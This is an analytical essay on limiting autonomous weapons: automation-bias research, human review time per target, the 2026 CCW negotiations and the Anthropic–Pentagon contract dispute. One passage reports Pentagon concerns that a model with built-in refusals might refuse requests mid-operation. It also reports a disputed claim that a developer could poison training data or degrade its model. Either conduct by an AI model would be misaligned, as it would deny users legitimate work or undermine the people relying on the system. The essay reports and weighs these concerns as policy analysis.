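Limiting the area a weapon can search reduces the chance of a false match. If software mistakes one civilian vehicle in a thousand for a radar, as in the earlier example, the chance of at least one false match is about 86 per cent in the district with 2,000 civilian vehicles. In a quarter of that area, with 500 vehicles, the chance falls to about 39 per cent. A long flight reverses some of this reduction because new traffic keeps arriving.

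A cap on engagements limits how much damage a mistaken target profile can do before a person notices. The chair's September suggestions dropped "number of engagements" from the list of limits, on the view that "scale of operation" already covered it. Norway and Nigeria asked for it to be restored. Norway argued that a weapon should need fresh authorisation after a set number of strikes, which is a good argument for any aircraft that carries several missiles but matters little for a munition that can explode only once.

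The ICRC had asked states to keep the detail of these measures. Its delegate pointed out in September that the measures set no threshold for area or time and largely describe what armed forces already do. Israel, the United States and South Korea understood them as tools to use where suitable, and Canada did not accept them as cumulative obligations. Some flexibility is reasonable, since a ship's gun and a loitering munition need different limits. But each weapon needs some numerical limit, and a rule that lets the user choose it should at least require the user to record it before launch.

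The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. The named officer in the last row is in that position if he lacks the information, time or abort button required by the other four rows.

### Whether people check what they approve

All of this assumes that people who are allowed to reject a machine's suggestion will sometimes do so. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own evidence, or to overlook what the machine did not flag.

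*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, tested automation bias in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, and could then change their answer after advice attributed to a human analyst or to an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI tended slightly to distrust the AI's advice. People with a little knowledge were the most prone to follow it too readily, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. Harder tasks and descriptions of the adviser as highly competent also changed how people responded. The participants were members of the public at a screen, with no commander waiting for an answer, so the study is better evidence about who over-trusts AI than about how often officers do.

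*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, describes two experiments that came closer to the decision to kill. More than 500 people classified briefly displayed images as enemies or civilians and chose whether to fire in a simulated drone strike. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants changed their minds in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50. However, the images were deliberately ambiguous, and people should defer more when they are unsure.

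Training is the usual remedy, and the evidence for it is mixed. Horowitz and Kahn's curve suggests that deep knowledge helps. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, who reviewed decades of studies in 2010, concluded that experts and novices both show automation bias and that instructions don't prevent it. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 physicians who had all taken a course in AI diagnosed six written cases with a chatbot's help. Half of them received wrong advice in three of the cases, and this group scored about 14 percentage points lower than the other half. The physicians had time, expertise and a warning that such systems err, though their work differs from a targeting officer's.

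The best-documented military case dates from 23 March 2003, when an American Patriot air-defence battery near the Iraqi border shot down a British Tornado and killed its two crew. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the Tornado's identification signal did not register. According to the British inquiry, the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. Ten days later, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

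People approved firing on the Tornado, but their approval added nothing because they had only the machine's own classification to go on. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights through the Patriots' area and nine engagements of ballistic missiles. With so few real threats, even one false alarm per 10,000 flights would produce about four false alarms, nearly a third of all alarms. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's terms, the system failed to track the most important reason not to fire, that the aircraft was friendly, and no one at the console understood the system well enough to suspect the error.

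Evidence from Gaza is more recent and more disputed. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, from interviews with six intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man. The officers believed about one in ten of those marked had been marked wrongly. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently. The officers were anonymous and the military has released no review records, so outsiders can't tell whether 20 seconds was typical.

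There is even less public evidence about the war with Iran in 2026. According to IANS, the Washington Post reported that Anthropic's model helped American forces find close to 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, a Bulgarian retelling of the same report, makes the larger claim that the model helped "detect and destroy" them. Neither version gives the number of reviewers, the time they took or the number of suggestions they rejected. If people approved the strikes, the model was part of a decision-support system, and Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons did not apply.

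### Minutes per target

The average review time per target is the number of reviewers multiplied by the minutes available, divided by the number of targets. Twenty reviewers with 1,000 targets to review in one hour have 1.2 minutes for each. Over 24 hours they have 28.8 minutes if all twenty work around the clock, or 14.4 minutes if they work in two shifts of ten. If two people on each shift must separately examine every target, each has 7.2 minutes per target.

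The hourly case has a real basis. In 2024, Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology described how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps was using Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting software. The corps had a targeting cell of about 20 people and aimed, in exercises, to make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour. Those decisions included rejecting targets as well as choosing them.

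The rate reported for Iran averages one target every 86 seconds, but staff may have studied many of those targets for months before the war. Fixed sites such as air bases can have long files, so a late check may only need to confirm that nothing has changed, but mobile launchers have no such file. Israel's former chief of staff Aviv Kochavi said that in 2021 another system produced 100 targets a day in Gaza, compared with about 50 a year previously. At 100 targets a day, even a small team could put hours of work into each one. But if officers spent 20 seconds on each name, as Abraham's source described, twenty of them would clear 1,000 names in under 17 minutes.

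A drafter can also start from the required review time and calculate how many reviewers are needed. If two reviewers must each spend ten minutes on a target, reviewing 1,000 targets in an hour takes about 333 reviewers. An army with fewer must either strike fewer targets or review each one less thoroughly, and a rule that fixes the ten minutes forces it to make that choice openly.

Review time alone is a poor measure, because a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it. The share of bad targets that reviewers catch is a better one. If a list of 1,000 targets contains 100 errors and reviewers catch half, they approve 50 wrong targets, however long they take. Armies could measure this share by planting known errors in the list during exercises, much as airport security managers send dummy weapons through the scanners. A military customer could share the result with a supplier to show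 that its humans were really in the loop, without revealing any real targets.

### The verification clause

On 26 September 2026 the Washington Post reported that American and Russian diplomats had removed a requirement that humans review AI-identified military targets before an attack. According to IANS, the newspaper relied on documents and three people familiar with the closed talks, where delegates spent nearly 15 hours on the text on the last day. Fakti.bg reported that the deleted clause covered only "certain" targets.

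The earlier drafts support this only in part. The December 2025 rolling text contains no duty to verify each target that software identifies. The nearest provision, on the chain of command, includes "assessment of legal obligations by a human", particularly of the effects of the identification, selection and engagement functions. Sari's article for the Lieber Institute shows that the June draft kept the human assessment. A commander could satisfy this provision with one assessment before launch. The Post may have been paraphrasing it, or describing stronger wording from the final days. A literal duty to review every target would have banned autonomous weapons outright, because they select their targets after the last human decision.

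The open sessions show that the provision was at risk before the last day and that the United States and Russia were not its only opponents. Israel asked to keep only the first sentence of the subparagraph, on the chain of command, and to drop the legal and ethical assessment, which it called "confusing". On 3 September the chair split the subparagraph in two, apparently as a compromise, but kept the disputed part because many delegations considered it essential, according to the United Nations transcript. The next day, diplomats told Reuters that American and Russian opposition put agreement in doubt (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). Austria later complained that "a few delegations", which it did not name, had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

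Neither government answered the Post's questions about the deletions, but both had explained their general position. The American delegate said on 3 September that the text must state legal principles accurately and clearly mark whatever is not law. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the United States had argued earlier that "context-appropriate human judgment and control" was a new term rather than a requirement of humanitarian law, and that states read such terms differently. It preferred to spell out existing legal duties and specific measures that help fulfil them. At a United Nations meeting after the report's adoption, Russia's delegate told the other parties that human control was important but that each state should decide its form.

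Some supporters of the text also criticized the deleted words on predictability and explainability. The United Kingdom said that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning, and Australia and Singapore wanted a qualifier such as "adequately", according to another United Nations transcript. The delegate of Ukraine, which was fighting a war with drones at the time, instead called the requirement "ordinary common sense", because any responsible user wants a weapon that behaves reliably.

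The American point about accuracy is fair, because humanitarian law obliges attackers to take feasible precautions but does not prescribe a human check of each sensor match. That justifies labeling a measure as good practice, which the word "should" already did in December, but it does not justify deleting it. The Russian position would leave no basis for comparing one army's control with another's.

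The adopted elements still require control and human judgment. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said it understood that they set no new legal standard and don't demand constant direct control. A commander who wants to know how many minutes to spend checking a target will therefore have to look to his own army's rules. A supplier could require that check in a contract, which would need the consent of only one customer.

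## Getting states to agree on a limit

The same check could be added to a CCW protocol only if none of the 128 parties objected. The chair asks for objections instead of holding a vote, so a government that dislikes a proposal can let it through by staying silent.

### How a protocol comes about

A new protocol has to pass four stages:

1. The parties give a group of experts a discussion mandate, which sets the topic and the number of meeting days. One objection can prevent the group from meeting or narrow what it may discuss.
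2. They then give the experts a negotiating mandate to draft an agreement. One objection keeps the work at the first stage.
3. A meeting of the parties adopts the finished protocol. One objection here can waste years of drafting. A draft protocol on cluster munitions failed at this stage in 2011, when supporters of a stronger rule refused to join a consensus on a weak one.
4. Each state decides whether to ratify the protocol, which means formally accepting it as binding. The protocol enters into force six months after the twentieth state does so. No government can stop the others at this stage, but none has to join them.

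A government can also object before any of this begins. In November 2024 Russia would confirm the rules of procedure for the parties' annual meeting only if the meeting restricted observers. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) describes how the parties had to meet informally as a result. A year later the regional groups struggled to find anyone to chair the meeting. According to the United Nations' *Final report* (2025), a Ugandan ambassador's nomination depended on cutting the meeting to one day without a general debate. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* reports that the meeting lasted 31 minutes.

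The convention offers a partial way around the veto. In September 2026, Panama suggested that states explore Article 8, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference on a new protocol. But the conference must adopt the protocol the same way states adopted the convention, which was by consensus. A majority could therefore call the conference over a state's objection, though that state could still block the protocol.

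### Thirteen years of mandates

The parties first asked for an informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons in 2013, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. After three meetings, the Fifth Review Conference of 2016 set up the GGE, which agreed on eleven guiding principles in 2019. At the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, the ICRC and several campaign groups pressed for treaty negotiations. The parties agreed only to continue discussions, according to Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate ‘killer robots’* (2021). Amnesty International UK blamed opposition from Russia and the United States.

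The parties have changed the experts' task a few words at a time:

| Year | What the parties asked the experts to do |
|---|---|
| 2013 | "discuss the questions related to emerging technologies" in this area |
| 2021 | "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
| 2023 | "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" |
| 2026 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

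The 2023 mandate was the group's first to run for three years. In remarks published by the Dutch government as *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, the GGE's chair said the longer period let the group concentrate its efforts. Campaigners thought it gave opponents of a treaty more time to delay it. Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* describes the mandate as a "long-winded way" of telling the group to keep gathering ideas.

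The group's report of 4 September 2026 left the question of a treaty to the parties. According to an automatic UN transcript, the chair presented recommendations that the review conference endorse the elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions" and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Russia and Austria could both accept this because neither had to concede anything about the next step.

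Support for negotiations had meanwhile grown. In August Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW parties ready to negotiate, and by the end of the September session there were 70. Brazil called for negotiations on behalf of 47 states, and Algeria did so on behalf of the African parties.

### The conference of November 2026

States came to the Seventh Review Conference with incompatible timetables. On 22 October, a coalition of 50 states led by Ireland had called for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), citing the Guardian. Experts would negotiate for 25 days in 2027, two and a half times the GGE's usual number of days per year, and send a draft protocol to that year's annual meeting. Seven countries, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, proposed opening negotiations on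 rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). They wanted to finish within a year. The United States proposed a five-year process towards a non-binding instrument, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch replied that states can agree on a treaty in 15 months.

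On Monday 16 November Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union and civil-society organisations, take part in the debate. The parties could not adopt an agenda without agreement on that point, and the formal proceedings stopped before noon. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, was still looking for a solution six hours later. Delegates continued their discussions informally and in private.

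A clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Magnus Løvold followed the drafts for Lex International, which supports a treaty. By Thursday evening, the proposal's operative parts were all in square brackets, which mark words diplomats have not agreed on. Some delegations wanted to replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument". Russia also demanded changes to passages unrelated to autonomous weapons, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*.

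On Friday a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term that puzzled delegates because the CCW is already a framework convention. During the night the majority gave way in steps, first accepting a plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", and then dropping the presumption. At about 2 a.m. the text on the screen was "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m. "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone. The conference ended just before 5 a.m.

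Russia's head of delegation reportedly insisted that he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. If that was true, he could not concede, so any movement had to come from the majority. The majority also had more to lose by then, since the GGE's mandate had ended and the experts would have no work if the conference ended without a decision. But Russia had said in September that it wanted a new mandate and that taking the subject to another forum would be counterproductive. Failure to agree would have made such a move more likely, so the majority had some leverage too, although it kept conceding.

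Accounts of American conduct differ. Løvold blames both Russia and the United States. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* reports that diplomats told the Guardian Russia had obstructed the talks deliberately and in bad faith, while the American delegates looked for a statement everyone could accept. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* quotes Thöni as saying only that "some delegations" had objected to the word "negotiate", so Russia may not have been alone in objecting. The two governments could both have opposed binding rules while behaving differently during the talks.

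The dispute about observers had other consequences. Egypt, which has signed the convention but not ratified it, was either kept out of the closed negotiations or affected by the exclusion, and its delegation shouted at the president on the last day. According to Anews, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, regretted that procedural disagreements had stopped the conference from reviewing how well states implement the existing convention.

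### What "elaborate" leaves open

The new mandate, as quoted by Løvold, gives the experts until 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They may also recommend the instrument's legal status, including whether it should be a binding protocol. Nakamitsu said the path to a binding instrument was "still open". Løvold stresses that the instrument's adoption as a protocol could still face further delay at a later meeting.

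The word "instrument" can mean a treaty, a declaration or a set of guidelines. In 2002 the CCW's parties gave experts a mandate to negotiate an "instrument" on explosive remnants of war, and a year later they adopted a binding protocol. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) repeats the Guardian's statement that the CCW has passed no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. That is true only if one leaves out the 2003 protocol on remnants. The protocol also shows that the parties can adopt one at an annual meeting, without waiting for the next review conference.

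The 2002 mandate, however, used the verb "negotiate". "Elaborate" lets Russia take part in drafting and still say in 2028 that it never agreed to make a treaty. The 2021 mandate also used "elaborate", and it produced no instrument. Since then, the object of the verb has changed from "measures" to "elements" to "instrument", so the experts now have to produce a document that could stand alone.

Deleting "prohibitions and restrictions" may prove as important as changing the verb. Thöni said the work would clarify which weapons states can prohibit under humanitarian law and which they can regulate, but a delegation that wants no prohibitions can point out that the parties removed the phrase. If the experts fail to agree by 2028, the parties will need a new consensus just to continue.

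### What governments want, and why

The United States argues mainly that the experts' work is unfinished. At the preparatory meeting in September, its delegate said that the experts had lacked time to agree on how existing rules apply to autonomous weapons and when states should review modified systems, according to the United Nations transcript. The delegate asked for a mandate of several years, more sessions a year and subgroups on legal and technical questions. States would also voluntarily exchange information about their own practice. A longer process could produce a more exact text, but the American proposal would have used the extra time to prepare a nonbinding document. In November, American delegates said that Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed human control of autonomous weapons that week.

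Russia's objection goes further than maintaining that humanitarian law is sufficient. Its delegate said in September that the GGE should remain "a forum for discussions", so its refusal to accept the word "negotiate" two months later was no surprise. Campaigners suggested to AFP that Russia blocked the agenda to avoid criticism of its own alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine, a motive that outsiders can't verify.

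China has kept its position vague. In September it supported developing rules within the CCW and hoped for "consensus-based negotiations" on the next mandate, not on a treaty. In October it abstained on the General Assembly's call for treaty talks. In November the Guardian placed it among the countries that supported or were open to a new protocol. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls this a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". As long as Russia and the United States object, China does not have to show whether it would accept a binding rule.

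India is more explicit about its reasons, saying it wants time for structured deliberation, rules that don't impede legitimate research, and no "stigmatization" of new technologies. Its ambassador also said that states "inhabit different security realities" and warned against parallel sets of rules. Israel's delegate stressed that the GGE's elements do not settle the nature of any agreement and offered to continue discussions under a new mandate. Like the United States and Russia, Israel resisted a timetable for binding rules before the conference.

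Ukraine was among the states that supported a protocol or were open to one, according to the Guardian's report as relayed by LB.ua. The country increasingly depends on drones with autonomous functions. But Ukrainian manufacturers expect people to keep making the decision to strike, even as reconnaissance drones fly without operators, according to РБК-Україна's *Росія не зняла заперечень*. A protocol that left strike decisions to people but allowed autonomous reconnaissance would place few limits on Ukraine, whereas a broad ban could limit a weapon that still works when Russia jams its radio link.

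The press accounts of Britain, France and Germany conflict. Retellings of the Guardian's November report list all three among the countries that opposed a new binding law and preferred a non-binding agreement. The same report says that European states supported a protocol or were open to one, and France and Germany had joined the October call for a negotiating mandate. Their statements in September help to explain the confusion:

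- France said that the next mandate could be one for negotiations, but that it was ready to accept another that commanded consensus. In November it promoted a mixture of binding and non-binding rules.
- Germany called for work on a "meaningful instrument" and did not say whether it should be binding.
- The United Kingdom asked for a mandate with "broad support" and did not call for negotiations. It did not join the October statement either.

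The description therefore fits Britain best. France and Germany supported negotiations but were open to non-binding rules, so a reporter could place them on either side.

States that want a treaty have come to see more discussion as a way to avoid a decision. Austria argued that another mandate for discussion would not settle the issues the last one left open, and that without common rules each country would interpret the law for itself. New Zealand said that binding rules would set common standards and strengthen compliance. Panama proposed cutting the meetings to five days at most if the parties merely renewed the old mandate. The ICRC's delegate said the old mandate was finished, calling it an "ex-mandate".

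In its advocacy paper, the ICRC also cites a success within the CCW, whose parties banned blinding laser weapons before they were widely used. Autonomous weapons are a harder case, because several armies already have them and expect to rely on them more.

### Why the General Assembly cannot settle the matter

Governments blocked by the consensus rule in Geneva can still win votes in the UN General Assembly in New York, where each member state has one vote and the majority decides. The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and also includes every member, has voted on autonomous weapons each autumn since 2023.

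| Year | Votes in favour in the First Committee | Main request in the resolution |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | A report by the Secretary-General on states' views |
| 2024 | 161 | Informal consultations in New York |
| 2025 | 156 | Completion of the GGE's elements with a view to negotiations |
| 2026 | 163 | Negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons |

Stop Killer Robots welcomed the 2025 vote as a reason to start negotiations "with all those who are willing to do so". The full assembly votes again at the end of the year, usually with the same outcome but a slightly different count.

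In October 2026 the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against the request. Nine countries abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia. The support is impressive because almost as many states voted in favour as in 2023, even though the request had become much stronger. The opposition also carried more weight because it now included the United States, which had voted in favour in 2023 and 2024.

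These votes cannot bind the minority because the UN Charter lets the assembly recommend rules on weapons but not impose them. Repeated votes can help show that a rule of customary law exists, meaning an unwritten rule that states follow because they regard it as law. But custom also requires matching practice, especially by the states most affected, and a state that objects persistently while the rule is forming can remain exempt. The five opponents include some of the countries whose practice would matter most.

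A majority of states can use the UN General Assembly to start or finish a treaty even if a few states object. In 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty at a UN conference, and days later the General Assembly adopted the same text by vote. The treaty binds only the states that joined it.

### Declarations without legal force

Governments have also tried non-binding promises, which need neither consensus nor ratification. In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on responsible military use of AI and autonomy, and more than 50 states endorsed its commitments on matters such as legal reviews, training and testing. Since the same year, governments have met at summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). BTW Media reports that only 35 of the 85 states at the 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, signed its non-binding principles, and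 that the United States and China declined. Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* reports that the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the problem a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each government fears that its own restraint will help a less scrupulous enemy. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* connects the American retreat with President Trump's 2025 strategy, which promises dominance in autonomous weapons. Declarations are quick to write and can spread useful habits among armies, but the 2026 summit suggests that the leading powers are reluctant to accept limits even when they are not legally binding.

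### Leaving the CCW

States that want a treaty could negotiate it elsewhere, either in a conference set up by the General Assembly or in a process run by a group of governments, like those that produced the treaties banning mines and cluster munitions. The participants could then choose majority voting. Fortune (2021) reported that, after the failure of 2021, some observers thought this approach might offer the best opportunity in years for effective action. Løvold drew the same conclusion in 2026.

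Such a process could move faster and produce a stronger text. Reaching Critical Will reports that Austria had warned the GGE that a poor definition adopted just to reach consensus could damage the subject for decades. The United States maintained that the group could have both quality and consensus. A separate treaty could also include the more than 60 UN members that are not parties to the CCW. It could cover policing too, which the CCW cannot easily do because it applies to armed conflict. That would address the ICRC's worry about governments that use such weapons against their own populations.

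The main argument against leaving the CCW is that the most important military powers would probably stay away. Singapore, which also hopes for binding rules, said in September that a treaty without the states most capable of building these weapons would "hardly be considered effective". South Korea and India feared that several forums would produce conflicting rules. These objections are serious, but a CCW protocol would not bind Russia and the United States either if they refused to ratify it. The CCW's advantage depends on whether staying there makes them more likely to consent. Russia's refusal to accept even the word "negotiate" is evidence that it does not. The American delegation's detailed work on the elements is some evidence that it does, at least on shared interpretations of existing law.

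A majority of states favor a treaty, but some of them are reluctant to negotiate it outside the CCW. South Africa wanted a negotiating mandate but cautioned against moving the talks out of the CCW. Norway called the CCW "uniquely well suited" to the task. Brazil considered it the best path, though not one to follow indefinitely. If states had walked out in 2026, some of the treaty's supporters might therefore not have joined them.

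States could instead prepare a text outside the CCW while the GGE works until 2028. A credible alternative would give Russia, which wants the subject kept in the CCW, a reason to compromise there. But small delegations would have to staff two sets of talks, and the plan would work only if enough governments decided beforehand what result in 2028 would make them leave the CCW talks.

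## Getting a company limit into a military contract

A company can adopt a limit on autonomous weapons without any government's consent. It needs consent only when a defence ministry wants to buy its product, and by then keeping the limit may mean losing a large customer.

### Why companies adopt limits and drop them

Google adopted its limit after a staff protest. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which applied machine learning to drone video, and Google supplied software that picked out objects such as vehicles. After the press reported the contract in March 2018, several thousand employees told Google in a signed letter that it should not be in "the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. In June the company announced that it would let the contract expire. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, then published the AI principles containing its promise about weapons. The principles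 still allowed other military work, such as cybersecurity and training. Other suppliers took over Maven, which grew into the targeting software that the 18th Airborne Corps tried out in its exercises.

The promise helped Google keep engineers who could easily find other jobs, and the company gave up little business by making it while it had few military customers. When Google withdrew it in February 2025, Demis Hassabis, who runs the company's AI laboratory, and his colleague James Manyika cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. Several rival laboratories were seeking defence work by then, so an engineer who objected had fewer places to go. A year later more than 100 Google workers asked for limits on the military use of the company's Gemini models, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex*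 (2026), compared with the thousands who had signed in 2018.

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy forbade "military and warfare" uses. The company then deleted that phrase but kept a ban on developing or using weapons. It said it wanted to allow national-security work such as cybersecurity tools for the Pentagon's research agency. By the end of the year, it had also agreed to work with the arms maker Anduril on defences against drones. Few people would object to either project, but under the narrower ban OpenAI has to decide what counts as a weapon each time a customer proposes military work.

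Researchers and robot makers have also made joint pledges. In July 2018 more than 2,000 researchers and about 160 organisations promised the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, that they would not take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Hassabis and Elon Musk both signed, and Musk's company xAI later accepted the Pentagon's terms. In October 2022 Boston Dynamics and five other firms, including the Chinese company Unitree, promised not to weaponise their general-purpose robots or help others to do so. In 2024 Chinese state television showed soldiers on exercise with a rifle mounted on a robot dog that looked like a Unitree model. Unitree has said that it does not sell to the military, and it may well have kept its promise, since anyone who buys a robot can mount a rifle on it.

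Neither pledge includes a penalty for breaking it. A contract gives the supplier a remedy if the customer breaches it, but the supplier first has to persuade the customer to sign.

### The Anthropic negotiation

The fullest public account of Anthropic's attempt to get its limits into a military contract is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). The judge wrote it before any trial, relying on documents and sworn declarations from both sides.

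American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since November 2024 through Palantir, a software contractor. From March 2025 the Pentagon also used Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers with its own usage policy. That policy dropped some civilian restrictions but, according to Anthropic, still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The District Court found that the department had not objected to the usage policy up to this point.

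The conflict began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform for the department's three million military and civilian staff. The department wanted to be able to use every version of Claude for "all lawful uses", and wanted the same for its contractors and subcontractors. Such a term, called an any-lawful-use clause, removes the supplier's list of forbidden uses and leaves the law as the only limit. Anthropic eventually accepted it with two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

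The company therefore gave up most of its restrictions, but each side could still claim the other was asking for something new. Amodei (2026) pointed out in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the company's contracts had never included the two uses. The department could answer that it was buying for a much larger group of users and did not want to train them in one supplier's rules.

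Emil Michael, a principal negotiator for the Pentagon, said in a sworn declaration that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, swore that the company had never sought to dictate how the government conducts its missions, and Anthropic said it had offered contract language expressly disclaiming that authority. Both accounts can be true, because a company can disclaim any say in operations and still keep the power to grant exceptions. But a commander who needs an exception will see little difference between that power and a say in operations.

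On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, published an AI strategy signed by Secretary Pete Hegseth. It requires models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Hegseth gave officials 180 days to add standard language allowing any lawful use to every contract for AI services. His negotiators had been discussing terms with Anthropic, but after the strategy was published, a concession to the company would have contradicted his written order.

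Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and said other vendors had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk and keep it from working with the department's partners and other agencies. Hegseth also said he might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to obtain Claude without the restrictions. Amodei called the two threats contradictory because one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

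Amodei had already told Michael that he would respect a decision to choose another vendor, and had offered to help with an orderly transfer. The department sent new wording in the last days before the deadline. Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026) reports Anthropic's reply that the wording "made virtually no progress" on the two exceptions. The company refused to sign. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. The designation and two lawsuits followed.

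### What each side feared

The department's main argument was that military command should rest with officers, because they answer to elected officials and a software company's managers don't. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The department also had a practical worry that, because contractors build Claude into their own products, a usage policy can bind an officer who has never read it.

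Michael added that during active military operations, an Anthropic executive had questioned how the forces were using Claude. He later explained that the executive had commented to a software vendor, and he identified no attempt to stop the use. In a memorandum supporting the designation, he warned that the company could poison the model's training data or let the model degrade. Anthropic's head of public-sector work swore that the company can't access, alter or shut down a model running in a classified network, and Michael's reply did not dispute this.

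The government still has a narrower but better objection, which is that a model with built-in refusals may refuse a request in the middle of an operation without anyone at the company doing anything. An officer couldn't find the reason by inspecting the model's parameters. The Pentagon could test for refusals before deployment, but it could hardly test every request that might come up in a war.

Anthropic feared errors that nobody could undo. It doubted that Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and it worried that Claude, if used for surveillance, might break the law by retrieving far more information than anyone intended. Kaplan said that giving up the two limits would "undercut Anthropic's core identity". The company held out at some cost, since it had expected several hundred million dollars of public-sector revenue in 2026.

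Amodei's argument about surveillance is also relevant to weapons. He wrote that the government may legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, because the law has not caught up with what AI can do with such records. A promise to stay within the law excludes little when the law is permissive, and American law does not prohibit autonomous weapons as a class. Defense One (2026) similarly interpreted the any-lawful-use order as requiring only that a use of AI meet the legal standard the department applies to force in general.

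The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that the department had no interest in either of the disputed uses: mass surveillance, which he called illegal, and autonomous weapons without human involvement. Common Dreams quotes him as saying that access for all lawful purposes would keep Anthropic from "jeopardizing critical military operations".

The department may have refused to rule out these uses, even if it didn't want them, because a promise to one supplier encourages the next to ask for another, and each promise can lead to a dispute about its meaning. A government may also expect to need autonomous weapons later, as Amodei himself did. Anthropic could reply that it had asked for only two promises, and that a customer who expects to change its mind gives the supplier a good reason to get them in writing.

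### What the other suppliers accepted

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February and published parts of it the next day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social-credit scoring. The contract is less strict than the list because it allows "all lawful purposes" and its weapons clause applies only where an existing rule requires human control.

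OpenAI relies on other measures to close this gap. It provides its models only through the cloud, not on "edge" devices, meaning computers in the field or on board a weapon. It runs its own "safety stack", which includes classifiers, programs that check what goes into and out of the model for forbidden uses. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances also work with the government. OpenAI describes these people as "in the loop", a phrase that in debates about weapons refers to people who approve attacks. OpenAI says they help the government and improve the system over time, but doesn't mention any role in approving attacks.

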